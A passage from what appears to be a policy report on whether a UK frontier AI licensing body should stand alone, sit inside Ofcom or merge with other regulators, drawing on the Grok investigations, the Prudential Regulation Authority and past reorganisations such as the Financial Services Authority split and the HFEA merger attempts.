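Now suppose a single regulator does all three jobs. Larkspur files one report, one team asks for the logs, and an investigator who sees both the passwords and the test results connects them on the fifth day. The regulator orders Larkspur to move the leaked messages to a sealed archive, which satisfies both the privacy and licensing staff.

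| Problem | Three regulators | One regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Nobody links the passwords to the router attack | One team can link them, but the Online Safety Act still leaves out most private chats |
| Duplicated demands | Three requests for the same logs | One request, if the teams agree on what they need |
| Conflicting orders | Larkspur receives both and has to ask which to obey | A director chooses before Larkspur receives anything |
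| Delay | Each regulator waits for the others' evidence | The case waits if managers are busy with other duties |

The single regulator does better in this example, mainly because it connects the evidence sooner. That advantage depends on the teams talking to each other, which a merger makes easier but does not guarantee. Parliament would also have to allow one team to use documents that another had obtained under a different power.

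### The Grok investigations

A real case in January 2026 had some of the same features. People were reportedly using Grok, an AI chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the ICO followed on 3 February.

Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate how X handled images on its network, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The ICO investigated both X and xAI, including xAI's development of Grok. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* called the arrangement confusing and asked why the online safety regulator could not enforce online safety.

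A merger alone would not have solved that problem, because the gap was in the Online Safety Act and a merged regulator would have enforced the same Act. The overlap helped, because the ICO could investigate a company that Ofcom largely could not.

By mid-October Ofcom had gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Some of those nine months went on procedures that protect the company's right to reply, so having fewer regulators would not necessarily have sped up the decision. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Grok's developer had stopped British users from generating pornography with the standalone chatbot. But nine months would be far too long to wait for a decision on a model that can break into office networks. Whether it stands alone or is part of a general regulator, a licensing body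 needs the power to suspend first and hear the company's full case afterwards.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain's main arrangement for overlaps of this kind is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in July 2020. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The DRCF describes itself as a voluntary forum, so it cannot give its members orders. According to a DRCF policy paper, one of its original goals was to help resolve tensions where its members' rules meet.

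Most of the DRCF's published work consists of research, events and advice. Its *Annual Reports* list a paper on AI agents, a forum on responsible generative AI and a hub for innovators among its outputs for 2025/26. For 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) plans a shared research programme, a study of consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of regulatory measures for managing those risks. This work can help regulators notice a problem early, but it does not settle which of two conflicting orders Larkspur should obey.

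The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar criticism in December 2021. According to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*, the committee called the forum "a small step" and worried that it had no robust way to coordinate objectives or resolve conflicts between regulators. The forum was little more than a year old then, and its members have since done much more together, but it is still voluntary. Malcolm told MPs that the ICO and Ofcom were working bilaterally on the Grok case.

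Adding a frontier licensing body to the forum would help only a little. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the same MPs that four members was about right, partly because coordination gets harder as a group grows. With *n* members, the number of pairs that may need an understanding with each other is

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Four members make six pairs, and there would be 21 pairs if the licensing body, the AI Security Institute and the Equality and Human Rights Commission all joined.

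### Duties to consult, lead agencies and joint rules

Freeman and Rossi (2012) give the fullest account of the alternatives to merger in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. They argue that overlaps are unavoidable in modern government and that legislators should usually manage them instead of merging agencies. The US Congress often gives several agencies a role on purpose, because each has different expertise or because legislators compromised over who should be in charge.

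A duty to consult can be weak or very strong. The table applies Freeman and Rossi's examples to Larkspur's logs, which the licensing body wants to keep and the ICO wants to delete.

| Duty | American example | What the licensing body must do |
|---|---|---|
| May consult | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it registers a pesticide | Ask the ICO only if it wishes |
| Must consult | Any agency whose project might harm a protected species | Ask the ICO, then decide |
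| Must answer publicly | The EPA, when other departments comment in time on pesticide rules | Publish the ICO's advice and its own response |
| Must normally follow advice | The energy regulator, when it licenses a hydropower dam | Accept the ICO's advice unless this would conflict with its legal duties |
| Needs consent | The Interior Secretary, on rules for coal-mining waste | Wait until the ICO agrees |

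The duty to consult on protected species is formally weaker than a veto but often works like one, because an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and defeat in court. Freeman and Rossi also warn that where each agency has a veto, an interest group may be able to disable the whole system by capturing just one. Requiring consent would therefore be a poor rule for emergencies. The licensing body should be able to suspend Larkspur's model immediately and consult the ICO within a day or two. It has more time when it writes general rules, so a duty to respond publicly to advice would suit those better.

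A lead-agency rule determines which agency takes charge when several have powers over the same matter. In 2009 the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the EPA would lead on energy ratings for appliances and the department on ratings for buildings, with a joint board to oversee both. For Larkspur, the licensing body could lead whenever it suspected a severe danger. Ofcom and the ICO could keep investigating, but they would have to give the licensing body a day's notice of any order that would change the model, destroy evidence or reveal the flaw. The ICO should lead if the only problem is a leak.

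Agencies with overlapping duties usually settle which one leads through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that courts generally cannot enforce. Many of these memoranda are never published. Parliament should therefore put the lead-agency rule in a statute, since a company facing two conflicting orders needs to know which one is binding.

Sharing data is easier to arrange by agreement. In 2005 the American energy and futures regulators agreed how one could request trading data from the other and who it could then pass the data to. A similar agreement would let the licensing body see which passwords had leaked without waiting for a formal request. It would need stricter terms for data the licensing body shares, because few people at Ofcom or the ICO should see a working method of attack.

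Joint rules require the most work. Before 2009, American carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of standards: federal fuel economy standards, federal greenhouse gas standards and California's own greenhouse gas standards. A company could pay a fine instead of meeting the fuel economy standard, but the EPA could not accept fines in place of meeting its greenhouse gas standard. Staff from the two federal agencies met regularly, often daily, and wrote one joint rule with a special route for small manufacturers. The main gain was that carmakers could build a single fleet that met all three sets of standards. For AI, the obvious candidates for joint rules are a common definition of a reportable incident, one form for reporting it and one format for logs.

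Joint rules made up only 3.9 per cent of US federal rules in 2010, which suggests that agencies find them burdensome or unattractive. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites research finding that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. Legislators therefore do not need to require every kind of cooperation, but voluntary cooperation is least reliable when agencies disagree.

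Compulsory coordination also has drawbacks. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that it can blur who is accountable and make executive agencies less responsive to the president. Now that *Slaughter* has made commissioners easier to dismiss, some members of Congress might welcome that reduced responsiveness.

### The argument for one regulator

Advocates of merger can reply that these duties would be unnecessary if Parliament had not divided the work. Every consultation takes time, and a company can exploit each boundary between regulators, which it could not do if there were only one. Larkspur could describe its assistant to Ofcom as a private chat service and to the licensing body as an ordinary search feature. According to Freeman and Rossi, American banks were reportedly appealing to friendlier regulators for help against stricter ones before the 2008 financial crisis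 was over.

It also gives companies one point of contact. Malcolm told MPs that firms sometimes criticise regulators' "sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision, because the firms want answers to all their questions from every part of government. Small developers would benefit most because they cannot afford a separate team for each regulator.

The best argument for merger may be that one regulator can examine all of a company's conduct. While Ofcom was investigating Grok's images, it found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proof of age, and X changed its service. An investigator with a narrower remit might not have looked, or might have had to refer the matter elsewhere. A regulator that knew Larkspur had understated its data leak would also have good reason to distrust the company's report on the model's hacking ability.

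Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies moves their coordination problems inside a single agency. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined work from more than 40 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Years later, government auditors found that disputes over drug investigations continued, which risked duplicating work and putting officers in danger.

Disputes inside a merged regulator are also harder for outsiders to see, whereas a separate ICO could object in public. Suppose the privacy staff want to warn Larkspur's users at once, and the cyber staff want to wait for the router to be fixed. A director decides to wait, and nobody outside learns that anyone disagreed. If an attacker uses the leaked passwords the next day, Parliament will find it hard to discover who gave what advice.

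This reply is weaker than it seems, because separate regulators can also settle disagreements in private calls and unpublished memoranda. Separation makes disagreements visible only if the regulators have to publish them. Parliament could also require a merged regulator to publish its internal disagreements, but staff who criticise their managers would need legal protection. Several designs between separation and merger provide some of that protection.

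### Protecting a unit inside a host

The designs below can be added one at a time. Each removes a different power from the host regulator's board.

To create a ring-fenced unit, Parliament names it in a statute, gives it a purpose and a head, and bars the host regulator, perhaps Ofcom, from moving its money or staff to other work. In Larkspur's case, the unit would still have engineers even if Ofcom were busy with an online safety crisis. A budget rule alone would still let Ofcom's board overrule the engineers.

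In one design, Parliament gives the power to grant, refuse and withdraw licences to a separate committee named in statute instead of Ofcom's board. The unit's staff prepare the file, Larkspur responds, and the committee votes and gives reasons. Larkspur can appeal to a tribunal but not to the board, so it gains little by offering the board a concession on online safety.

*Shared technical staff.* Engineers can work for several teams. Breeze told MPs that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Some of them could probably help to trace a data leak. The statute should give the licensing committee priority in using named staff in an emergency. It should also specify which evidence those staff may take from one case to another, or Larkspur will challenge the resulting decision in court.

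In a planned spin-off, Parliament starts the unit inside a host regulator and arranges in advance for it to leave. Britain's nuclear safety regulator began in 2011 as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate corporation in 2014. An AI statute could set a date for an independent review, perhaps after five years, and list what the reviewers should consider, such as the number of applications, the unit's ability to recruit and any interference by the host. The statute should also let ministers transfer staff, records and existing licences, so that Larkspur's licence would not lapse on the day of the move.

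A host has little reason to invest in a unit that will soon leave, and ministers may keep postponing the separation. Parliament could deal with the delay by making separation automatic after a favourable review unless both Houses vote to stop it. Leaving the unit where it is would be better than separating it before it can pay for its own laboratory and support staff.

### The Prudential Regulation Authority

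The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is a good British example of a protected unit. It began work in April 2013, after Parliament broke up the Financial Services Authority, as a subsidiary of the Bank of England with its own board. Parliament abolished the subsidiary in 2017. The Bank is now legally the PRA, but it must use its PRA powers through a Prudential Regulation Committee.

The Governor of the Bank of England chairs the Prudential Regulation Committee. Its other members are several deputy governors, the chief executive of the FCA and at least six outsiders the Chancellor appoints. The Bank's board, the Court of Directors, cannot make the committee's regulatory decisions. A different committee sets interest rates. The Prudential Regulation Committee decides how to supervise a bank that would struggle after a rate rise, but it has no vote on the rise.

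The PRA charges fees to the banks and insurers it supervises, and the Bank has to account for its PRA work separately. The Bank also publishes an annual report on that work, which goes to Parliament. The Treasury can recommend that the committee consider particular aspects of economic policy, but the committee does not have to follow the recommendation.

The PRA and the FCA use several of Freeman and Rossi's tools to work together. A company that wants to become a bank applies only to the PRA, but the PRA needs the FCA's consent to approve the application. The law also requires the two regulators to coordinate and to publish a memorandum explaining how they do so. The PRA can tell the FCA in writing not to take an action that the PRA thinks could threaten financial stability. A frontier licensing unit could use a similar power to delay an announcement that would reveal Larkspur's router flaw.

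| Protection | PRA | What the law should provide for an AI unit in Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A statutory committee uses the PRA's powers | A licensing committee decides, and Ofcom's board cannot overrule it |
| Members | At least six outsiders, alongside senior Bank officials | A majority from outside Ofcom, on fixed terms, with limited grounds for dismissal |
| Purpose | Its own objectives, with safety ranked first | Preventing severe harm ranks above growth |
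| Money | Fees and separate accounts, but the Court approves the budget | A protected minimum budget that Ofcom's board cannot reduce |
| Staff | Employees of the Bank | The unit's head controls hiring, pay and transfers |
| Reports | An annual report to Parliament | Reports that Ofcom's board cannot edit |
| Disputes with other regulators | A duty to coordinate and a published memorandum | A lead-agency rule, a deadline for settling disputes and published reasons |

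The right-hand column is stricter than the PRA's own rules in several places because Ofcom would be a less natural host for an AI unit than the Bank of England is for the PRA. The Bank has to protect the whole financial system, which a bank failure can damage, so it has its own reasons to want a strong PRA. Ofcom could do its postal and broadcasting work well even with a weak AI unit. The PRA is also large enough to influence the Bank's decisions, whereas a new AI unit might have a few dozen staff and no established allies.

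The Governor's position is another feature that Parliament should not copy. He chairs both the committee that supervises banks and the one that sets interest rates, which helps him see connections but gives one person influence over both. If Ofcom's chair led the licensing committee, Larkspur could still raise the age checks on its video site with the person presiding over its licence application. Parliament could prevent this by requiring the committee's chair to come from outside Ofcom.

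## What happened when other regulators were merged or separated

Parliament created the Prudential Regulation Authority by breaking up a larger regulator, which an earlier government had formed from nine existing bodies. Governments often reorganise regulators, and some of the results are relevant to where to put an AI licensing office. Learning from a reorganisation requires knowing what the government joined or split, why, what measurably changed afterwards, and what else could explain the change. Official reviews usually cover the reasons well, but few can isolate the effect of the reorganisation.

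### Taking safety away from a promoter

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether the stations were safe enough to license. Critics thought these duties conflicted, and hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems strengthened their case. Some engineers at the commission's own laboratories doubted that the systems would stop an overheating core from melting, and opponents of nuclear power accused the commission of playing down those doubts. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

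Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research. President Nixon had asked for one in 1973, and the Arab oil embargo that autumn made his request more urgent.

The split changed less than it appeared to. Since 1961 the head of regulation had reported directly to the commissioners, not to the general manager who ran the rest of the agency, and the licensing staff moved to the NRC together. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. It concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. The commission could compel witnesses to testify, so this is fairly good evidence that staff can carry an agency's habits into a new institution.

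American utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 and only four in 1975. The new regulator, the NRC, probably didn't cause the drop, because it had barely opened. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly after the oil embargo, and borrowing had become expensive.

The NRC later drew complaints of both leniency and excessive caution. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to limit the owner's costs. By 2024 Congress was more worried about excessive caution and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

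The Minerals Management Service had a more direct conflict, because it leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and also enforced safety rules on their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into three. Revenue collection moved to its own office that October, and leasing and safety became separate bureaus a year later.

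All three agencies stayed in the Interior Department, so a secretary who wanted faster drilling could still press the safety bureau. A presidential commission on the spill had recommended more protection through an independent safety agency inside the department, with a director on a fixed term. That design is close to a ring-fenced unit.

The commission thought the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight, but also found that the service lacked money, training and technical knowledge. Carrigan's book disputes how much the service's structure was to blame. After the spill, the government also suspended deepwater drilling for several months, wrote stricter rules for wells, appointed a new director and hired more inspectors. Other oil companies also saw BP paying tens of billions of dollars for the disaster. Even if accidents had become rarer, nobody could have told which of these changes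 was responsible.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that restructuring had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in the new safety bureau's investigations and enforcement, and that staff still relied on procedures from before the spill. The bureau was then more than four years old, about the same age as the NRC at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

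### The queue at the Building Safety Regulator

Britain's latest separation involves the Building Safety Regulator, which, like a frontier licensing office, must give permission before work begins. Parliament created it after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. It was placed inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety and had once housed the nuclear safety regulator. Since October 2023, developers have needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before starting construction of a tall residential building.

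The Building Safety Regulator's target for a decision on a new building is 12 weeks, but press reports in mid-2025 put the typical wait at about 36. The government responded that summer with new leadership, more staff and a plan to take the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive. Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025) records a minister explaining the transfer of the regulator's powers to a new arm's-length body under the housing ministry. The transfer took effect on 27 January 2026.

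| Period | Host | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | HSE | Typical wait of about 36 weeks for a new building |
| End of September 2025 | HSE, with a new leader | 94 old applications for new buildings still open |
| December 2025 | HSE, with a new leader | 40 old applications still open |
| After January 2026 | None | Typical wait of 13–15 weeks; about 34 weeks for repairs to existing buildings |

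The wait fell by more than half between the first and last rows, but much of the improvement came before the separation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported the fall from 94 old cases to 40 while the legal change was still pending, and thought the efficiency drive of the new leader, Andy Roe, was having an effect. The Building Safety Regulator's *January 2026 news and updates* (2026) reported that the regulator had made more decisions in the last quarter of 2025, when it was still part of the HSE, than in any earlier quarter.

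Changes in working methods are a more plausible cause. In September 2025, while it was inside the HSE, the regulator began sending bundles of applications to outside suppliers, while its own teams kept most of the applications for new buildings. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026) described the bundled cases as significantly faster, though the regulator was still evaluating the method.

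The figure of 13 to 15 weeks is Roe's own estimate, reported in Urban Living News' *Gateway 2 approvals move closer to 12-week target, says BSR*, which also reported a backlog of about 280 repair schemes. Applications for repairs and new buildings moved to the new body on the same day, yet repairs still took about 34 weeks on average. That average probably includes many old cases, so it may overstate the wait for a new applicant. Still, if separation had been the main cure, it should have had more effect on both queues. Lawyers writing in Chambers' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator* had warned that leaving the HSE would not by itself solve the delays.

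The move also changed which ministers oversee the regulator. The housing ministry had promised 1.5 million new homes, so its ministers have a stronger interest in quick approvals than the HSE did. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending for Parliament, advises departments to identify and answer concerns about ministerial control when they bring in an independent body (*Assessing business cases for changes to arm's length*, 2011). This advice seems equally useful when a regulator leaves a host body that separated it from a minister with targets to meet.

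The regulator is also unlikely to keep its narrow remit for long. The government's announcement, *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026), presents the separation as preparation for a single regulator for the whole construction industry, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had recommended.

### What Ofcom saved

Ofcom began work in 2003 with the duties of five bodies. Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006) lists them as the telecoms regulator, the agency that managed the radio spectrum, separate authorities for commercial television and commercial radio, and a commission on broadcasting standards. According to the National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006), they were merged because broadcasting, telecoms and the internet were converging. A company could send television down a telephone line, and a regulator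 that knew only one of the two industries would have struggled to oversee that service. The merger was not a response to failure at any of the five bodies.

In *The creation of Ofcom* (2006), the National Audit Office judged that merging regulators to form Ofcom had brought many of the expected benefits, but criticised the failure to decide at the outset how to measure success. It called creating new organisations from mergers "fraught with difficulty and costs". The government was then proposing more than 30 other mergers.

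Ofcom's costs were easier to track than its results, but published figures conflict on whether the merger that created it had paid for itself by 2010. The National Audit Office (2010) repeated its earlier estimate that the merger had cost up to £80 million. The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010) reported that Ofcom was spending about £122 million a year, 27 per cent less than its five predecessors. That implies the predecessors had cost about £167 million a year, and a saving of £45 million a year would repay £80 million in less than two years. But the same article put Ofcom's total savings since its creation at only £23 million, which would not cover that cost. The two savings figures probably start from different baselines.

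Even the larger saving does not measure how well Ofcom regulated. The National Audit Office saw many good signs in communications markets, but Ofcom had not shown how its spending contributed to them. New technology and investment by competing companies, for instance, contributed a lot to faster broadband. New European telecoms rules also took effect in 2003 and would have applied to Ofcom's predecessors as well.

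After the merger, Ofcom still depended on ministers for much of its money. In 2009/10 it received £75.7 million from the business department, mainly for managing the radio spectrum. That was more than half of what Ofcom spent that year. Large companies also challenged its decisions, and defending appeals had cost it over £1 million a year since 2007/08. A frontier licensing office could expect similar challenges from applicants with much more money at stake.

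Ofcom's duties continued to grow after the original merger. It took over the regulation of post in 2011 and of the BBC in 2017, and Parliament added online safety in 2023. Convergence explains the addition of online safety well, but it hardly explains postal regulation. A general regulator with a reputation for competence is a convenient place to put new duties, and each added duty takes some of the board's time.

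### Solvency at the Financial Services Authority

The strongest evidence about how a board spends its time comes from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the British government began to set up in 1997. The FSA took bank supervision from the Bank of England and combined it with the supervision of insurers, investment firms and others. The government had sensible reasons for this. Banks were selling insurance and trading securities, so several regulators might each supervise part of a group without any of them seeing all of it. The collapse of Barings bank in 1995 had also damaged the Bank of England's reputation as a supervisor.

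The FSA had to supervise both conduct (how firms treat their customers) and solvency (whether firms can pay their debts). Conduct draws steady complaints, but solvency seldom attracts attention until a bank is about to fail.

In its 2007 review of the FSA, shortly before the crisis, the National Audit Office wanted the regulator to do more to demonstrate its impact, understand what its activities cost, and streamline its processes for the benefit of industry and consumers. These were reasonable requests, but meeting them would not have revealed that a bank was running out of money. Within months, customers were queuing outside branches of Northern Rock in the first run on a British bank in well over a century.

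The reviews that followed found that the FSA had neglected solvency. Its internal auditors reported in 2008 that three heads of department had been responsible for Northern Rock in about three years, and that two of them ran departments that mainly supervised insurers. The 2009 *Turner Review*, by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, concluded that, with hindsight, the regulator had focused too much on conduct. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board reviewed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the solvency of banks.

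This count is probably the best direct evidence from any of the cases that one of a regulator's duties can crowd out another. It does not depend on anyone's memory or on whether a disaster later occurred. The FSA itself also admitted the fault, and it had little reason to exaggerate it.

But the FSA might have neglected solvency even without its conduct duties. Ministers at the time wanted light regulation of the City of London, and the report on the Royal Bank of Scotland acknowledged that tougher supervision would have met political resistance. International rules also let banks hold too little capital. Most supervisors, economists and bankers thought the system was safe, so a separate solvency regulator would probably have made the same mistake.

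The United States divided financial supervision among several agencies, and the financial crisis began there. The Netherlands had separated the supervision of solvency from that of conduct in 2002 and still had to rescue large banks in 2008. Australia had a similar division and came through the crisis well, but so did Singapore, where one authority did both jobs. These countries also differed in their housing markets and their banks' foreign investments, so comparing them proves little in either direction. The comparison does count against the claim that separation was either necessary or sufficient for coming through the crisis well.

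Parliament divided the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority took over supervising the solvency of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising conduct. British banks held more capital after the division than before the financial crisis, but new international rules would have required this even if the FSA had not been divided. The FSA had also begun recruiting more bank supervisors in 2008, so improvements began under the old structure, as they did at the Building Safety Regulator.

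The new conduct regulator, the FCA, also failed at its main job at least once. London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to ordinary savers, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. The FCA was no longer distracted by large banks' solvency, but it still oversaw tens of thousands of firms.

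### Two attempts to absorb the fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a small specialist regulator that has licensed a contested technology since 1991, may be the closest British precedent for a frontier AI licensing body. Fertility clinics need its permission to offer in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and laboratories need its permission to experiment on human embryos. Ministers twice proposed merging it into a larger body.

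In 2004, a review of the Department of Health's public bodies first proposed merging the HFEA with the new Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which would oversee the storage and use of human tissue and organs. According to Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA to become RAFT*, ministers wanted to cut the number of the department's public bodies from 38 to 20 and save £500 million. A draft bill in 2007 set out the merger, and a joint parliamentary committee examined it.

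A parliamentary committee rejected the proposed merger of the Human Tissue Authority (HTA) and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It noted that the HTA's work was about policing consent, while the HFEA dealt with much more complex moral questions about embryos. Progress Educational Trust's *Parliamentary committee recommends sweeping changes to the Human Tissue and Embryos* reports the committee's view that separate regulators would oversee these fields better. The committee's chairman, Phil Willis, said there was "very little evidence" of support for the merger.

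The Royal Society argued in its *Response to Scrutiny Committee on the draft Human Tissues and Embryos Bill* (2007) that the HTA needed different skills and experience from the HFEA, so a merger could leave both functions with less of the expertise they needed. The Society also feared that licence fees would rise too far, since fees then covered less than half of the HFEA's operating costs. The government dropped the merger, and Willis, by then a member of the Lords, recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority/Human Tissue Authority Debate* (2011) that nobody had tried to restore it when the later bill went through Parliament.

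The second attempt began in 2010, when a new government proposed transferring both bodies' functions to other regulators by 2015. Much of the HFEA's work would have gone to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries in England. Both sides made good arguments in a Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority/Human Tissue Authority* (2011). Baroness Thornton, who opposed abolition, asked who would take over the ethical work, since she could not imagine a hospital inspectorate doing it. She added that Parliament had spent more than 200 hours on the law the HFEA applied.

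Lord Winston, a pioneer of IVF who had run a clinic under the HFEA's rules, supported the government. He thought the authority had been essential at first, but that the public had become more sophisticated and no longer needed its reassurance. It could not prevent laboratory errors or stop patients from going abroad for treatments that British law forbade. His old clinic had to pay two extra salaries to satisfy the authority, and he put the average cost to a patient at about £300. Lord Mackay, who had introduced the original legislation, said IVF had become routine and might no longer need its own regulator, though he wanted the HFEA to keep its control of research.

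Their argument suggests that any specialist licence may be needed only for a time, because a technology can be novel enough to need its own regulator in one decade and ordinary in the next. Frontier AI differs in that the frontier moves. The models of 2023 may become routine, but by then a frontier office would be judging newer ones.

The government consulted in 2012 and backed down again. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2012/13* (2013) states that 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep it as a specialist regulator. Many respondents had a stake in the answer, and Stigler would have expected a regulated profession to defend a regulator that suited it. Parallel Parliament (2013) records that ministers dropped a planned power to abolish both bodies and ordered an independent review, which was to consider merging the two.

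### McCracken's estimate of the savings

McCracken (2013) read all 109 consultation responses for *Review of the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority* and interviewed about 40 of the respondents. He compared four ways to combine the two authorities. The most radical was a single body with one chair, one chief executive and one set of members. Two others kept the authorities as separate legal bodies with a shared chief executive, and one of those also shared a chair and the lay members. The mildest merged only the finance and resources teams.

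He estimated that merging those teams would save £2.8 million over ten years, or about £280,000 a year. A full merger would save only another £400,000 a year. Before subtracting the cost of the upheaval, the total saving of about £680,000 a year is 7 per cent of the £9.3 million that the two bodies expected to spend in 2014/15. He thought one reform of the data that clinics had to send the HFEA would save more than any of the mergers.

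McCracken weighed the savings against the risk of losing expertise, focus and public confidence, and recommended that the HFEA and the HTA share only support staff. He had found little overlap between their work. The HFEA dealt more with the Care Quality Commission than with the HTA, and the HTA dealt more with the medicines regulator than with the HFEA. Each already shared a building with the regulator it dealt with more, and McCracken advised against moving either. The Department of Health accepted that the two bodies should stay separate.

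McCracken's estimate of the savings from a merger is more reliable than his estimate of the risks. He could list the posts a merger would remove, but he had to rely on interviews to judge how it might affect expertise and confidence, and most of the people he interviewed worked with the regulators. His finding on overlap is also more reliable than his estimate of the risks, because he based it on what each body did.

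A decade later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) reached nearly the same conclusion, that a merger would probably bring no significant saving and might reduce public confidence. It recommended exploring more shared services, partly because the HFEA was so small that it depended on a few experienced managers. The HFEA is still separate, and the department's *Framework agreement between DHSC and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026) sets out relations between the two until 2029.

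The 2023 review credits the HFEA with helping to reduce twin and triplet births after IVF, which are riskier for mothers and babies. The HFEA did this by revising its code of practice and working with doctors' professional bodies. Better embryo freezing also helped, because clinics could transfer one embryo and store the rest. The HFEA had less success with unproven extra treatments, because it cannot forbid clinics to sell them to patients who have been told the risks. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for a debate that June, the HFEA complained that parts of the law were increasingly out of date and could not deal with fertility services sold online. Parliament had not given the HFEA new powers, even though it was a separate body.

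### Why the comparisons are weak

Governments usually reorganise a regulator when something has just gone wrong or when they want to save money. They also tend to change several things at once.

| Reorganisation | What came before it | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, split 1975 | Disputes over reactor cooling; oil embargo | Fall in reactor orders; new commissioners |
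| Minerals Management Service, split 2010–11 | Deepwater Horizon | Drilling pause, stricter rules, new director, more inspectors |
| Building Safety Regulator, separated 2026 | Long delays | New leader, more staff, bundled applications |
| Ofcom, merged 2003 | Converging industries | New European rules; spread of broadband |
| FSA, divided 2013 | Banking crisis | Higher capital requirements; more supervisors |
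| HFEA, not merged | Drives to cut public bodies | Pressure on all public spending |

Choosing the worst moment as the starting point creates an illusion of success. Suppose examiners score regulators each year, and luck affects the scores as well as quality. An agency with a terrible score probably had bad luck, so its next score should be closer to the average even if nobody does anything. If the average and spread of scores stay the same from year to year, the usual prediction is

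expected next score = average + r × (latest score − average)

where r is the correlation between one year's scores and the next. If the average is 60, r is 0.5 and an agency scores 30, its expected next score is 45. A minister who reorganised it after the bad year could claim a gain of 15 points from a change that had done nothing.

Disasters are even harder to interpret because they are so rare. No earlier spill from a US offshore well was as large as Deepwater Horizon's, so years without another would be little evidence of how well the new safety bureau works. The government auditors' findings about procedures are therefore more useful than accident figures.

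Ofcom's spending was 27 per cent below that of its predecessors, but regulators that stay separate can also plan large cuts. The HFEA and the HTA never merged, and their combined cost was due to fall by 35 per cent, from £14.4 million in 2010/11 to £9.3 million in 2014/15. This does not show that staying separate saves more, because the periods and duties differ and ministers were cutting budgets hard after 2010. It does give some reason to doubt that the merger accounts for all of Ofcom's saving.

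Auditors can also find that apparent savings were not real. The review that first proposed the HFEA merger cut the number of health bodies from 38 to 23 by early 2008, but WiredGov's *Releasing resources to the frontline* reports the National Audit Office's finding that more than half of the reduction in staff came from transferring posts elsewhere. The department also lacked a clear picture of how the bodies had performed before the changes, because it did not put performance data into a standard format until 2006/07, when many of the changes were already under way.

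The timing of the second measurement also matters. A reorganisation distracts managers, unsettles staff and can leave a regulator temporarily without its computer systems, so a review after one year may find only the disruption. After ten years, ministers, technology and the economy have all changed, so the effects of the reorganisation are hard to isolate. Reviewers examined Ofcom after three and seven years but could not connect its costs to its results.

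The cases still offer some useful evidence despite these problems. Some of the best evidence is about how people inside a regulator worked, such as the FSA board's agendas and the old procedures in the offshore safety bureau. Other evidence comes from the order of events, since an improvement that began before a separation cannot have resulted from it, although the prospect of separation might have motivated people to improve. A legislature creating an AI office could make later judgments easier by recording a baseline first, such as how long the AI Security Institute takes to test a model and how many serious faults it finds that the developer missed.

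### What carries over to frontier AI

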